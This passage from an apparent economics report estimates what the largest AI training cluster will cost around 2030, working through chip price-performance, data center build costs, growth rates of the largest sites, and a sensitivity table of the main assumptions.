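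An H100 that rents for $2.35 an hour and costs $0.40 an hour to run has 7.9 years left before its rent no longer covers its running cost if price-performance improves 25% a year, 5.9 years at 35% and 4.4 years at 50%. Rents have so far fallen more slowly than in any of these cases. Zeoli finds that the A100's rent has dropped only about 18% a year since 2020, partly because of the shortage.

The formula assumes that the owner has room for both old and new chips. If a site has no spare power, every old chip uses power that a better one could use. An H100 takes 1.4 kilowatts of facility power, which is enough for 3.2 H100e of Rubin racks at 8-bit precision. Those racks cost about $37,500, or $9,200 a year over five years. The electricity bill stays the same, so the owner gains by scrapping the H100 if the extra 2.2 H100e earn more than $9,200 a year. At 70% utilization, that takes a rent of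 only about $0.70 per H100e per hour.

Rents in late 2026 are several times higher than the break-even rent, so in a full site a high H100 rent is a reason to replace the H100, if the owner can get Rubin racks. At 16 bits, however, the same power runs only 1.4 H100e of Rubin, and the break-even rent rises to about $3.40, above what H100s rented for in October. Owners still doing 16-bit work therefore have much less reason to scrap their H100s.

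Goedecke notes that Titan, for example, could have kept running in 2019, but Oak Ridge preferred to spend its money and maintenance effort on Summit, its successor. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies the same idea in an economic model in which AI equipment loses value mainly because rivals advance the frontier.

### Replacing the largest cluster every two years

A lab at the frontier may need new chips long before the old ones stop bringing in revenue. According to *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last?* (2025), the computer scientist David Bader estimates that a chip is useful for training for 18 to 24 months, and then for serving users for about five more years. The lab's cost therefore depends on what happens to the old chips.

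Suppose a lab buys the $680 billion of servers in a trillion-dollar cluster and replaces them after two years, while keeping the buildings. If price-performance improves 35% a year and the resale price of the old servers falls to match, they are worth $373 billion at the end. The lab's yearly cost is then about $250 billion, not much more than the $220 billion for an owner who keeps the servers for five years. The yearly cost rises to $340 billion if the lab gets only half of that $373 billion for the old servers, and to $430 billion if it gets nothing.

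Selling $373 billion of used servers would be difficult, because that is more than a third of what the world is investing in AI in 2026, and the obvious buyers would be the same companies that are buying new chips. The lab would probably have to use the servers for its own customers or, instead of buying the cluster, rent it from a cloud company with enough other customers to fill it afterwards. A cloud company without enough other customers has to recover most of the price during the lab's contract. Zeoli finds that lenders already work this way, with loans against GPUs that run for three to five years and usually end before the customer's contract does.

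A company that reuses its chips also gives up income by training on them first. In Zeoli's example, an H100 that cost $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network, earns about $101,000 over six years after running costs. Half of that comes in the first two years. A lab that trained on the chip for those two years and rented it out for the other four would still take in about $51,000, enough to pay for it. But that chip benefited from the 2026 shortage in its later years, and a cluster built in 2030 may not benefit from a similar one.

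## Growth multipliers

Colossus, the largest known cluster in March 2025, held about $7 billion of hardware. If the price of the largest cluster grows by a factor of 1.9 a year, it reaches $1 trillion in late 2032, and if it grows by a factor of 3.5, in early 2029. Forecasters have published both multipliers, but the lower one describes clusters, while the higher one almost certainly describes training runs, whose cost has risen faster than the price of the machines they use.

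### From computing power to dollars

Most projections start from a trend in computing power and convert it into money with one identity:

*growth in spending = growth in computing power ÷ growth in price-performance*

In Situational Awareness, the largest cluster's computing power grows by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of 3.16, while the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35. Dividing the first factor by the second gives the yearly growth in the cluster's price, a factor of 2.3. Starting from Colossus's $7 billion, the price would reach about $600 billion by mid-2030. If a dollar's computing power stayed constant, it would reach about $3 trillion.

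Pricing a training run takes one more factor. A developer can do more training by building a bigger cluster or by using the same one for longer, so training FLOP grows with both:

*growth in training FLOP = growth in cluster FLOP/s × growth in run length*

A longer run uses up more of the chips' value, so it costs more, but the price of the cluster stays the same:

*growth in run cost = growth in cluster price × growth in run length*

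Both formulas treat MFU as constant, and the historical figures fit them well. Pilz and colleagues find that the computing power of the fastest company-owned clusters grew by a factor of 3.0 a year, measured by each machine's best speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits, while training runs got 1.4 times longer each year. The product is 4.2, which matches the annual growth they cite for the training computation of the largest models from 2018 to 2024.

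The same arithmetic run backwards gives a growth rate for cluster prices in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Training FLOP grows 4.6 times a year there, price-performance 1.3 times and run length about 1.13 times:

*4.6 ÷ (1.3 × 1.13) = 3.1*

Run length also explains most of the gap between the 1.9 that Pilz and colleagues found for cluster prices and the 2.4 that Cottier and colleagues found for run costs. Dividing 2.4 by 1.2, the yearly growth in run length that Cottier and colleagues use, leaves 2.0, and dividing by 1.4 leaves 1.7. Rising staff costs, which Pilz and colleagues give as a second reason, can't explain the gap because the 2.4 covers only hardware and energy.

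Pilz and colleagues calculate that if training runs kept getting 1.4 times longer each year, the largest ones in 2030 would last 16 months, longer than is efficient. If run length stopped growing, clusters would have to grow as fast as training FLOP, and cluster prices would grow as fast as run costs.

### The rates in use

| What grows | Years | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the largest cluster | 2022–2030, projected | 3.2× | Situational Awareness |
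| Computing power of the leading company | 2024–2027, forecast | 3.4× | Dean |
| Compute spending of the leading company | 2024–2027, forecast | 2.4× | Dean |
| Hardware price of the ten leading clusters | 2019 to March 2025 | 1.9× | Pilz and colleagues |
| Hardware price of the clusters behind leading models | 2016–2023 | 2.5× | Cottier and colleagues |
| Run cost of leading models | 2016–2023 | 2.4× | Cottier and colleagues |
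| Training FLOP of leading language models | since 2020 | 5× | Epoch AI |
| "Training costs" | not stated | 3.5× | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | since 2024 | 2.5× | Epoch AI |

The two 2.4 figures match by coincidence. Dean's is a forecast of one company's total spending on computing, and the other is a historical trend in the cost of single training runs.

Cottier and colleagues give 90% intervals for annual growth of 2.0 to 2.9 times for run costs and 2.1 to 3.0 times for purchase prices. Their results are more uncertain still because they had to estimate what Google's chips cost to make. Excluding the models trained on those chips, run costs roughly tripled each year. Pilz and colleagues give a much narrower interval for clusters, 1.8 to 2.1 times, but it doesn't account for the risk that their data missed the biggest machines.

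Epoch AI's two highest growth rates, 5× and 3.5× a year, come from a dashboard updated in November 2026, which defines only the 5×. Their ratio implies that price-performance improves 1.43× a year, close to the dashboard's own figure of 1.49×, so the 3.5× appears to measure growth in the cost of a training run. To get growth in cluster price, the 3.5× must also be divided by growth in run length. If run length grows 1.2× a year, the result is 2.9×. If it grows 1.4×, the result is 2.5×, the rate that Cottier and colleagues found for purchases.

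Two individual models give a rough check on the 3.5×. GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million to train, and GPT-4.5, released 23 months later, cost about $400 million, which implies growth of 3.3 times a year. But estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high as those from the method behind the $40 million figure. If the $400 million is a rental figure, the comparable cost for GPT-4 is nearer $80 million and the growth is 2.3 times a year.

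### Runs, clusters, companies and the world

The cost of training runs can grow faster than cluster prices for a while, even if runs don't get longer. The largest company clusters had about ten times the computing power that the largest training runs needed, so a developer could do a much larger run on a cluster it already owned. This extra growth ends once runs use the whole cluster.

A company's total computing power also grows at a different rate from its training cluster. In Dean's forecast, the leading company's computing power grows 3.4 times a year, but the share it uses for training runs falls from 40% to 20%. A single run uses 240,000 H100e around the start of 2025 and 2.9 million in late 2027, an increase of about 2.5 times a year. At Dean's prices, the hardware for a run goes from roughly $10 billion to $44 billion, or 1.7 times a year. So although Dean's scenario has the fastest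 growth in a company's computing power, the price of its training hardware grows more slowly than the historical rate Pilz and colleagues found.

World figures grow more slowly still. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and has grown 2.5 times a year since. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 gives growth of about 1.7 times a year in chip spending. A cluster can outgrow the world market only by taking a larger share of it, which limits how long its growth can last. If world AI spending grows 1.7 times a year from nearly $1 trillion in 2026, it reaches about $8 trillion in 2030. A cluster that grew 3.5 times a year from Colossus would cost $5 trillion by then, more than half of that year's spending. Colossus was about 2% of the $400 billion that Dean forecast for 2025.

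Aschenbrenner writes that overall compute investment will grow more slowly than "the 3x/year largest training clusters", and guesses 2x a year, but the 2x is growth in dollars and the 3x is growth in computing power. In his scenario, spending on the largest cluster grows 2.3x a year, and the world's total computing power grows 2.7x a year because each dollar also buys more. Measured in the same unit, the largest cluster outgrows the world total by a factor of about 1.2 a year, not the 1.5 implied by comparing 3x with 2x.

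### Dates for the trillion

Compounding the $7 billion from March 2025 gives these paths:

| Growth per year | Mid-2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Reaches $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | $16B | $56B | $0.2T | late 2032 |
| 2.4× | $21B | $120B | $0.7T | late 2030 |
| 3.5× | $34B | $410B | $5T | early 2029 |

The 3.5× row applies the growth rate of training run costs to the price of a cluster, so it belongs in the table only as a warning, or as the path if runs stop getting longer. Converting the rate to growth in cluster price moves the trillion-dollar date from early to late 2029 if run length grows 1.2× a year, and to mid-2030 if it grows 1.4× a year.

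All three paths cover only hardware. Adding $3.5 billion for Colossus's data center, and assuming building costs grow at the same rate as hardware costs, makes each date four to eight months earlier. On the 2.4× path, a complete cluster would then cost $1 trillion around mid-2030, when Aschenbrenner expects it.

Epoch AI took a different approach in its 2025 study of compute thresholds and capped the trend by hand. It had three scenarios for the hardware price of the largest training cluster in 2030:

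- $30 billion, if AI progress disappoints and developers finish the clusters under construction but build nothing larger.
- $200 billion, the median.
- $1 trillion, if investors expect automation to bring in trillions in revenue.

In early drafts, the median scenario was about $300 billion and the high scenario about $2 trillion. Epoch AI then added up the electricity that all the training runs in each scenario would need, decided the 2030 totals were unreasonable, and cut both scenarios. Even after the cut, the trillion-dollar scenario needs about 700 gigawatts for training worldwide, about as much as the highest published forecast for all AI data centers. Epoch AI calls this plausible but unlikely.

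The median scenario doesn't quite match its description. Epoch AI says the scenario extends growth of about 3 times a year until 2030, starting from $3 billion at the beginning of 2025. At that rate, the price passes $200 billion in late 2028 and $700 billion by the start of 2030. Reaching the scenario's $200 billion at the start of 2030 takes growth of only 2.3 times a year.

### The largest sites

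By late 2026, enough has been built to test these paths. Aschenbrenner's line starts in August 2022, so it passes 100,000 H100e in August 2024 and 1 million in August 2026. The next table compares it with Epoch AI's estimates of the largest single site on each date.

| Date | Largest site | H100e | Aschenbrenner's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 110,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 180,000 |
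| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 270,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 480,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 780,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 1.3 million |
| January 2028, planned | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million | 4.9 million |

Amazon built New Carlisle, in Indiana, for the AI company Anthropic. SpaceXAI now owns the two Colossus sites that xAI started.

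Aschenbrenner described his forecast as back-of-the-envelope, but its growth rate of 3.16 times a year is very close to the 3.3 (a doubling every seven months) that Epoch AI found by fitting the record-holders up to mid-2026. The fit has only ten data points, though, and most of the capacities are estimated from power supply and typical chips. When Epoch AI varied the data at random within its margins of error, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1.

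In dollars, the sites have grown more slowly than 3.3 times a year. Estimates for the GB200 generation range from $18,000 to $23,000 per H100e, which puts the cost of Colossus 2's hardware at $27 billion to $34 billion. Colossus had $7 billion of hardware twenty months earlier, so the cost grew 2.2 to 2.6 times a year. The identity gives a similar figure, since 3.3 divided by 1.49 is 2.2.

Electric power provides a third estimate. Epoch AI found that the record IT power at one site doubled every 10 months, which is growth of 2.3 times a year. The price per gigawatt changes slowly, so spending on the largest site should have grown at about that rate or a little faster. Together, the evidence puts recent growth in cluster prices close to 2.4 times a year, well above 1.9. This fits Pilz and colleagues' remark that their trend would be steeper if it included only company machines.

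Construction plans suggest slower growth through 2028. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expects Google's Goodnight site, with 2 million H100e; a site in Cedar Rapids, with 3.5 million; and Hyperion. From November 2026 to January 2028, the size of the largest site would grow by a factor of 2.2 a year.

The slowdown is sharper in power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin as the largest planned site, with 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. The largest site in November 2026 was New Carlisle, with 1,037 megawatts. If that figure doubled every 10 months, it would reach about 3.6 gigawatts by the time Fairwater is complete. Fairwater's total power, including cooling and other overheads, is about 3 gigawatts. Aschenbrenner's table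 lists 10 gigawatts for 2028, and his cluster would need 4.3 gigawatts even with more efficient chips.

Fairwater's price implies similar growth, of about 2.0 times a year. When complete, the site would cost more than $100 billion, about ten times as much as Colossus and its building cost a little over three years earlier. Its completion date has also slipped since November 2025, when Epoch AI expected Microsoft to finish by September 2027.

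Someone could still announce a bigger site for 2028, but a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. A record-breaking site for mid-2028 should therefore already be under construction in late 2026, and Epoch AI looks specifically for the largest sites. A trillion-dollar site for 2030 could start as late as 2028, so today's plans don't rule it out, but the price would have to grow tenfold in about two years from Fairwater's $100 billion in mid-2028.

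Rankings by electrical power and by computing power can differ. New Carlisle has a little over half of Colossus 2's H100e, because Amazon's chips do less computation per watt. Epoch AI gives two power figures for Colossus 2, 946 megawatts in its November ranking and 1,246 on its main data center page. The higher figure probably goes with 1.5 million H100e, at 0.84 kilowatts each. The lower one would give almost the same ratio for 1.1 million H100e, the size Epoch AI listed for the site in July.

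### The largest training run

Large sites don't prove that anyone has trained a model on a cluster of that size. By June 2025, Aschenbrenner's trend line in *Situational Awareness* called for a training cluster of about 300,000 H100e, costing around $15 billion and drawing 300 megawatts. In an audit of the (work) posted on an AI forum that month, the author found no company that had acknowledged a single job of that size. The largest jobs the author could verify used 100,000 to 150,000 chips and drew about 150 megawatts.

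The audit found the largest single job about half an order of magnitude behind the forecast, but world investment, chip production and electricity use roughly on schedule. Four big technology companies had planned about $320 billion of capital spending for 2025, while the forecast implied about $300 billion for the whole world. The author attributed the lag to networking, cooling and power supply, because the chips were available. Meta, for instance, had planned to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024 but seemed to have connected only about 100,000 in one network.

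A reader pointed out that Meta's Llama 4 had used only 32,000 H100s, which would put Meta's run an order of magnitude behind. The author expected xAI to reach 200,000 chips later in 2025, but Pilz and colleagues already had Colossus at that size in March. New Carlisle reached 300,000 H100e in the same month as the audit. The clusters were therefore on the line, and only the known training runs were behind it.

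By August 2026 the gap between the largest known training jobs and Aschenbrenner's line had grown from half an order of magnitude to a whole one. Poleg, in *Frontier training power draw*, uses Epoch AI's database of models to estimate that the largest training run draws just over 100 megawatts. At 0.9 to 1.4 kilowatts per H100e, that is 70,000 to 110,000 H100e, compared with 1 million on Aschenbrenner's line.

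This probably overstates the lag. Poleg finds that the power of the largest run has grown about twentyfold since GPT-3 in 2020, or 1.6 times a year. Even if chips became 1.4 times more efficient and runs 1.5 times longer each year, training FLOP would have grown only 3.4 times a year, whereas Epoch AI measures 5. The most likely explanation is that the power data lack some of the largest recent runs, whose developers publish almost nothing about their hardware. The AI Futures Project's guess that nobody had gone far beyond GPT-4.5 is evidence against this explanation, but it is limited by the same lack of published information.

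If the lag is real, companies are splitting their largest sites among several jobs. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest training run would use about 2.5 million H100e by late 2027 if training trends held. Only one site on its list, Cedar Rapids, should be big enough by then.

### Several sites, one cluster

The price of a site with several users is a poor guide to the price of a training cluster. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2. It counts buildings as one data center if they stand within about 10 kilometres of each other and share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. So Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100e may never work together on one model.

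Training across sites has the opposite effect. In mid-2026 Google had four data centers in and around Omaha and Lincoln, with about 510,000 H100e between them. The largest, in Council Bluffs, had 160,000. If Google linked all four for one run, counting by campus would understate the cluster's size by a factor of about three. At the growth rate of the record sites, that is about a year of growth.

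Analysts disagree about how far developers have gone in spreading training across sites. Epoch AI says clusters that span campuses are uncommon and that developers have demonstrated them only below the frontier. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, one of the largest models of its time, across several sites. They think a company's total computing power could become a better measure than that of its largest machine.

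The size of Stargate's largest cluster could depend heavily on whether its sites are counted together or separately. The project, spread over seven US sites, will cost $500 billion and should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If OpenAI linked all seven to train one model, it would have a $500 billion cluster in 2029, close to the 2.4× path with buildings included, which passes $430 billion in the middle of that year. No single Stargate campus is much larger than Fairwater. The New Mexico site, the third largest in Epoch AI's ranking by planned final size, should have 1,750 megawatts in 2028 and would cost about $77 billion.

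## Which assumptions move the total most

The number of chips affects the price of a 2030 cluster more than all the price assumptions combined. For a cluster of 100 million H100e, uncertainty about hardware, buildings and efficiency puts the total between about $560 billion and $1.3 trillion. With about a third as many H100e, the central estimate falls to $250 billion, and with about three times as many it rises to $2.5 trillion.

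### One rate for the whole cluster

The simplest model has one starting price and one yearly rate. At the $50,000 per H100e that Aschenbrenner assumes for GPT-4's cluster, 100 million H100e would cost $5 trillion. In Situational Awareness, he reduces that by the yearly improvement in FLOP per dollar. Six years of improvement give very different totals at different rates:

*$5 trillion ÷ 1.35⁶ = $0.83 trillion*

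*$5 trillion ÷ 1.49⁶ = $0.46 trillion*

*$5 trillion ÷ 1.66⁶ = $0.24 trillion*

The 35% rate is Aschenbrenner's, and the other two are Epoch AI's central estimate and upper limit for chips. In this model, a buyer at the highest rate pays less than a third of what Aschenbrenner expects.

But Epoch AI measured only chips, and a better chip makes the building around it cheaper only if the chip uses less electricity to do the same work.

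### Splitting hardware from buildings

A model with two parts lets each part get cheaper at its own rate:

*cluster price = number of H100e × (h ÷ gⁿ + k × b ÷ eⁿ)*

Here h is the starting price of servers and networking per H100e, g is the yearly improvement in price-performance (1.35 for 35%) and n is the number of years. The buildings term starts from k, the kilowatts of facility power each H100e needs, and b, the cost per kilowatt of the site and its electrical and cooling equipment. The yearly improvement in energy efficiency is e.

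Aschenbrenner's $50,000 per H100 covers the hardware and a share of the site. An H100 in a 2024 cluster needed about 1.4 kilowatts of facility power. At Bernstein's October 2026 estimate of $12.7 billion per gigawatt, or $12,700 per kilowatt, its share of the site cost $17,800. That leaves $32,200 for the hardware, a little less than large buyers paid in 2024. At 2024 energy efficiency, the buildings in the 2030 cluster would cost $1.78 trillion. Efficiency has improved about 34% a year, and six years at that rate divides the cost by 1.34⁶, to $310 billion, whatever happens to chip prices.

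| Yearly gain in price-performance | One part | Two parts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1.31T | $1.15T |
| 35% | $0.83T | $0.84T |
| 49% | $0.46T | $0.60T |
| 66% | $0.24T | $0.46T |

The one-part and two-part prices agree at 35%, because energy efficiency improves at almost the same rate. At higher rates, the two-part price falls less because it includes the cost of the buildings. Going from 35% to 66% cuts the one-part price by 71% and the two-part price by 45%. If the chips were free, the two-part price would still be $310 billion.

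Buildings' share of the $5 trillion hardly affects the central estimate. At 35% a year, the 2030 cluster would cost $834 billion if that share were 20% instead of 36%, and $845 billion if it were 50%. The share matters only when the two rates are far apart. At 66% a year, raising it from 20% to 50% increases the cluster's cost from $360 billion to $550 billion.

### Starting from 2026 prices

A forecast made in late 2026 can start from the current hardware price of $15,000 per H100e instead of guesses about the first two and a half years. The mixture of Rubin and GB200 racks behind that price needs about 0.6 kilowatts of facility power per H100e. Dean's forecast for 2027 was almost the same, at $15,000 and 0.55 kilowatts.

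From there to the middle of 2030 is three and a half years:

*hardware: $15,000 ÷ 1.35^3.5 = $15,000 ÷ 2.859 ≈ $5,250 per H100e*

*buildings: 0.6 × $12,700 ÷ 1.34^3.5 = $7,620 ÷ 2.785 ≈ $2,740 per H100e*

*100 million × ($5,250 + $2,740) ≈ $800 billion*

The cluster draws about 21.5 gigawatts and costs $37 billion per gigawatt, so its total is lower than the $970 billion that comes from multiplying 24 gigawatts by $40 billion. The 24-gigawatt estimate was projected from the H100s of 2024, and chips have since become slightly more efficient than that projection implied.

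Other prices per gigawatt would put the total above or below $800 billion. Epoch AI has lowered its estimate from $44 billion to $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction. Its estimate per gigawatt of facility power is about $30 billion, which would bring the cluster to $650 billion. SemiAnalysis uses $50 billion per gigawatt to estimate SpaceX's 2027 spending, and at that price the cluster would cost about $1.1 trillion.

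The $800 billion total leaves out power plants, which would add $50 billion to $75 billion. It also leaves out construction inflation, which at 3% a year would add about $30 billion to the cost of the buildings by 2030.

### Errors in prices and errors in rates

In the one-part model, a 10% error in the starting price changes the total by 10%, no matter how far ahead the forecast goes. The effect is somewhat smaller in the two-part model, where hardware makes up 66% of the $800 billion total, so a 10% error in the hardware price alone changes the total by 6.6%.

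An error in a yearly rate compounds over the length of the forecast. If a forecaster assumes that price-performance improves 45% a year and it really improves 35%, the yearly factor is only 7% too high, at 1.45 instead of 1.35. But the forecast will overstate computing power per dollar by 28% after three and a half years and by 54% after six.

A more recent starting point narrows the range of estimates. If price-performance improves 25% to 45% a year, the two-part model gives $650 billion to $1.15 trillion when it starts in 2024, and $680 billion to $960 billion when it starts at the end of 2026. The purchase date also matters. At 35% a year, the cluster costs about $930 billion at the start of 2030 and $690 billion at the end, so an estimate for "around 2030" can vary by about $240 billion.

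The same rule applies to growth multipliers, and those for cluster size are larger and less certain than those for price-performance. An annual growth multiplier that is 10% too high makes the projected cluster 41% too big in 2030, after 3.6 years, and more than twice the correct size after eight years.

### The sensitivity table

Each row of the table changes one input and keeps the others at their central values. The ranges come from the sections on chip prices, gigawatts, utilization, cluster life and growth. In the last three columns, the first figure is for the cheap case and the second is for the expensive one.

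| Input | Cheap | Central | Expensive | Cluster price | Annual cost | Cluster needed for a fixed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster size, H100e | 32M | 100M | 316M | $250B–$2.5T | $55B–$550B | $740B |
| Hardware price per H100e, end of 2026 | $12,000 | $15,000 | $23,000 | $690B–$1.08T | $150B–$240B | $640B–$1.0T |
| Yearly gain in price-performance | 45% | 35% | 25% | $680B–$960B | $150B–$210B | $630B–$890B |
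| Buildings, power equipment and cooling per GW | $9B | $12.7B | $20B | $720B–$960B | $160B–$190B | $670B–$880B |
| Facility power per H100e, end of 2026 | 0.44 kW | 0.6 kW | 0.92 kW | $730B–$940B | $160B–$200B | $670B–$870B |
| Yearly gain in energy efficiency | 40% | 34% | 29% | $760B–$840B | $170B–$180B | $700B–$780B |
| Server life | 7 years | 5 years | 3 years | $800B | $140B–$250B | $740B |
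| Useful share of peak FLOP/s | 38% | 25% | 16% | $800B | $170B | $490B–$1.2T |

The annual cost uses the same interest rate, building life and electricity price as the earlier estimate for a $1 trillion cluster. The central figure is $174 billion a year. Hardware accounts for 74% of that but only 66% of the purchase price, because servers wear out or become obsolete sooner than buildings. Server life therefore affects the annual cost about as much as the starting price of the hardware. A three-year server life is not extreme, since Bernstein's list of accounting lives, as reported by Cailian Press (财联社), runs from two to six years for Microsoft's computing equipment alone.

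The fixed run is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. The central case assumes that 25% of peak speed does useful work. The percentage is a share of the H100's 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s:

*2 × 10²⁹ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 25% × 8.64 million seconds) ≈ 93 million H100e*

At $7,980 each, those cost $740 billion. Developers who reach 38% need 61 million, and those who reach 16% need 145 million. A 200-day run would halve every figure in that column. A developer that trains with 16-bit numbers on chips like Rubin would need a cluster more than twice as large as the column shows.

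Energy efficiency has the smallest effect of any input. Epoch AI reports that leading chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, but also that their efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. The table uses these two rates as its range, which changes the total by about $80 billion. If the cluster still needed 0.45 kilowatts per H100e in 2030, as the projection by Pilz and colleagues implies, the total would be $1.1 trillion. If efficiency didn't improve at all after 2026, it would be $1.3 trillion.

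For buildings, the low value of $9 billion per gigawatt comes from Epoch AI's $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power at companies such as Google and 1.4 times elsewhere, so $12 billion becomes $8.6 billion to $10 billion per gigawatt of facility power. The high value of $20 billion is Nvidia's $60 billion minus its own $40 billion. Buildings would make up 26% of the cost of a cluster bought in late 2026 at the low value and 44% at the high value, compared with 34% in the central case.

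### The size of the cluster

A modest error in the growth rate is enough to change the cluster's projected size by half an order of magnitude. If the record keeps growing by Aschenbrenner's factor of 3.16 a year from the 1.5 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2, it reaches about 95 million by the middle of 2030, almost exactly his figure. At 2.3 a year it reaches 30 million, and at 4.4 a year about 310 million. Both of these growth rates fall inside Epoch AI's range for the largest sites.

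Construction plans support the low end. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100e in January 2028. For the largest site to reach 100 million by mid-2030, capacity would have to multiply by 3.7 each year, faster than it has grown so far. At the 2.2-fold annual growth that the plans imply for 2027, the largest site would have 27 million H100e in mid-2030 and cost about $210 billion, though a company could still announce a bigger one.

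Chip prices alone can't bring the cost of a cluster of 27 million H100e to $1 trillion. Even with the table's most expensive value for every input, the total is about $490 billion.

### Inputs that move together

Changing one input at a time assumes that the others stay fixed, but several of these inputs don't. The clearest case is starting price and starting power, which both depend on the chips a developer buys, so a cluster can't have Rubin's price and the GB200's power use. If the starting cluster is all Rubin racks, at $12,000 and 0.44 kilowatts per H100e, the 2030 cluster costs $620 billion. If it is all GB200 racks, at $23,000 and 0.92 kilowatts per H100e, the 2030 cluster costs $1.2 trillion. Both results are more extreme than those the table gives for changing price or power alone.

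The choice of number format also affects both price and electrical power. A developer that counts computing power in 16-bit arithmetic starts from about $25,000 and 0.97 kilowatts per H100e and ends up with a cluster costing $1.3 trillion. The format also changes the size of a "100-million-H100e cluster", so two forecasts are hard to compare unless both state which one they use.

Price-performance and energy efficiency also tend to improve together. Smaller transistors and number formats with fewer bits raise both, so the price of a gigawatt changes slowly. Epoch AI therefore prices every data center at the same cost per watt, regardless of its chips or opening date.

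With this link, a slowdown in chip design makes both parts of the cluster more expensive. If price-performance improves by 25% a year and efficiency by 29%, the cluster costs $1.0 trillion. If they improve by 45% and 40%, it costs $640 billion. The link also explains why efficiency looks much more important when analysts price clusters by the gigawatt. At $40 billion per gigawatt, a 45-gigawatt cluster costs $1.8 trillion, while the two-part model gives $1.1 trillion for the same power. Pricing hardware by the watt implies that price-performance stalls whenever efficiency does. In the two-part model, price-performance can keep improving when efficiency stalls, as might happen if competition reduced Nvidia's profit margin.

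Price-performance doesn't track efficiency exactly, though. If the price of a gigawatt, $38 billion in this model, rises 8% in each of the next two generations, as it did from the GB200 to Rubin, the cluster costs about $950 billion. That is the same as keeping efficiency gains at 34% a year while price-performance improves only 26% a year, which is near the bottom of its range.

Scarcity raises the price of new chips and keeps old ones in use longer. SemiAnalysis reports that memory prices rose sixfold within a year, pushing up the cost of new hardware, while rents for H100s recovered. Bernstein's analysts reportedly expect operators to keep GPUs running as long as possible when computing power is short.

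For the annual cost, these two effects nearly cancel:

| Hardware price, end of 2026 | Server life | Annual cost of the 2030 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| $23,000 | 7 years | $195B |
| $12,000 | 3 years | $205B |
| $23,000 | 3 years | $350B |
| $12,000 | 7 years | $120B |

If scarcity drives both inputs, only the top two rows are likely, and the annual cost is much more certain than the separate ranges suggest. The third row is possible if the shortage is of electricity, because an owner who scraps working GPUs to free up power pays high prices for GPUs and uses them for fewer years.

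The price of chips also affects how many a company buys. If chips turn out 30% more expensive than a forecaster expected, the company will probably build a smaller cluster rather than spend 30% more. This makes the dollar total more predictable than the table implies, and the computing power less predictable.

A standard way to combine ranges is to convert each input's effect into a proportional change, square the changes, add them and take the square root. The result is only rough here because the ranges don't all have the same probability. Treating all five price and efficiency inputs as independent gives a total of $620 billion to $1.2 trillion for 100 million H100e. Assuming instead that starting price moves with starting power, and price-performance with energy efficiency, widens the range to $560 billion to $1.3 trillion. The links between inputs therefore matter, but less than the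 choice of starting chip.

Adding the cluster's size to the same calculation gives a range of $240 billion to $2.8 trillion, and size alone gives $250 billion to $2.5 trillion. Knowing every price in the model exactly would therefore barely narrow a forecast of the largest cluster's cost without knowing how many H100e it will have.

### Fixing the budget at $1 trillion

Someone can also start from the money. If a company decides to spend $1 trillion on a cluster in 2030, price-performance has no effect on the price, and all of the uncertainty moves to the number of H100e:

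*H100e = $1 trillion ÷ price per H100e*

At the central price of $7,980 per H100e, $1 trillion buys 125 million H100e, which draw 27 gigawatts. At prices from $5,600 to $13,000, it buys between 75 million and 180 million. That is 3.9 to 4.25 orders of magnitude more than GPT-4's cluster of about 10,000 H100e.

If a scenario fixes the budget, a lower chip price buys a bigger cluster. In the GB200 era, Bernstein calculated that a company buying custom chips from a designer with a profit margin of around 50% could get nearly 19% more racks for the same capital, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. If the scenario fixes the number of H100e instead, the same discount lowers the price of the cluster.

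Aschenbrenner's table holds the number of H100e fixed, but he also suggests that $1 trillion might buy 4.5 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4's cluster instead of 4, which holds the budget fixed. On the late-2026 evidence, that looks too optimistic. Even with every input in the two-part model at its cheapest value, $1 trillion buys about 220 million H100e, or 4.35 orders of magnitude more. Reaching 4.5 would require price-performance to improve faster than 45% a year, or buildings to become much cheaper.

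The uncertainty is wider still for the size of the training run a budget can pay for, because that also depends on utilization. With central values, a $1 trillion cluster does about 2.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. The total ranges from 1.0 × 10²⁹ with 75 million H100e and 16% utilization to 5.8 × 10²⁹ with 180 million H100e and 38% utilization, a factor of nearly six for the same budget.
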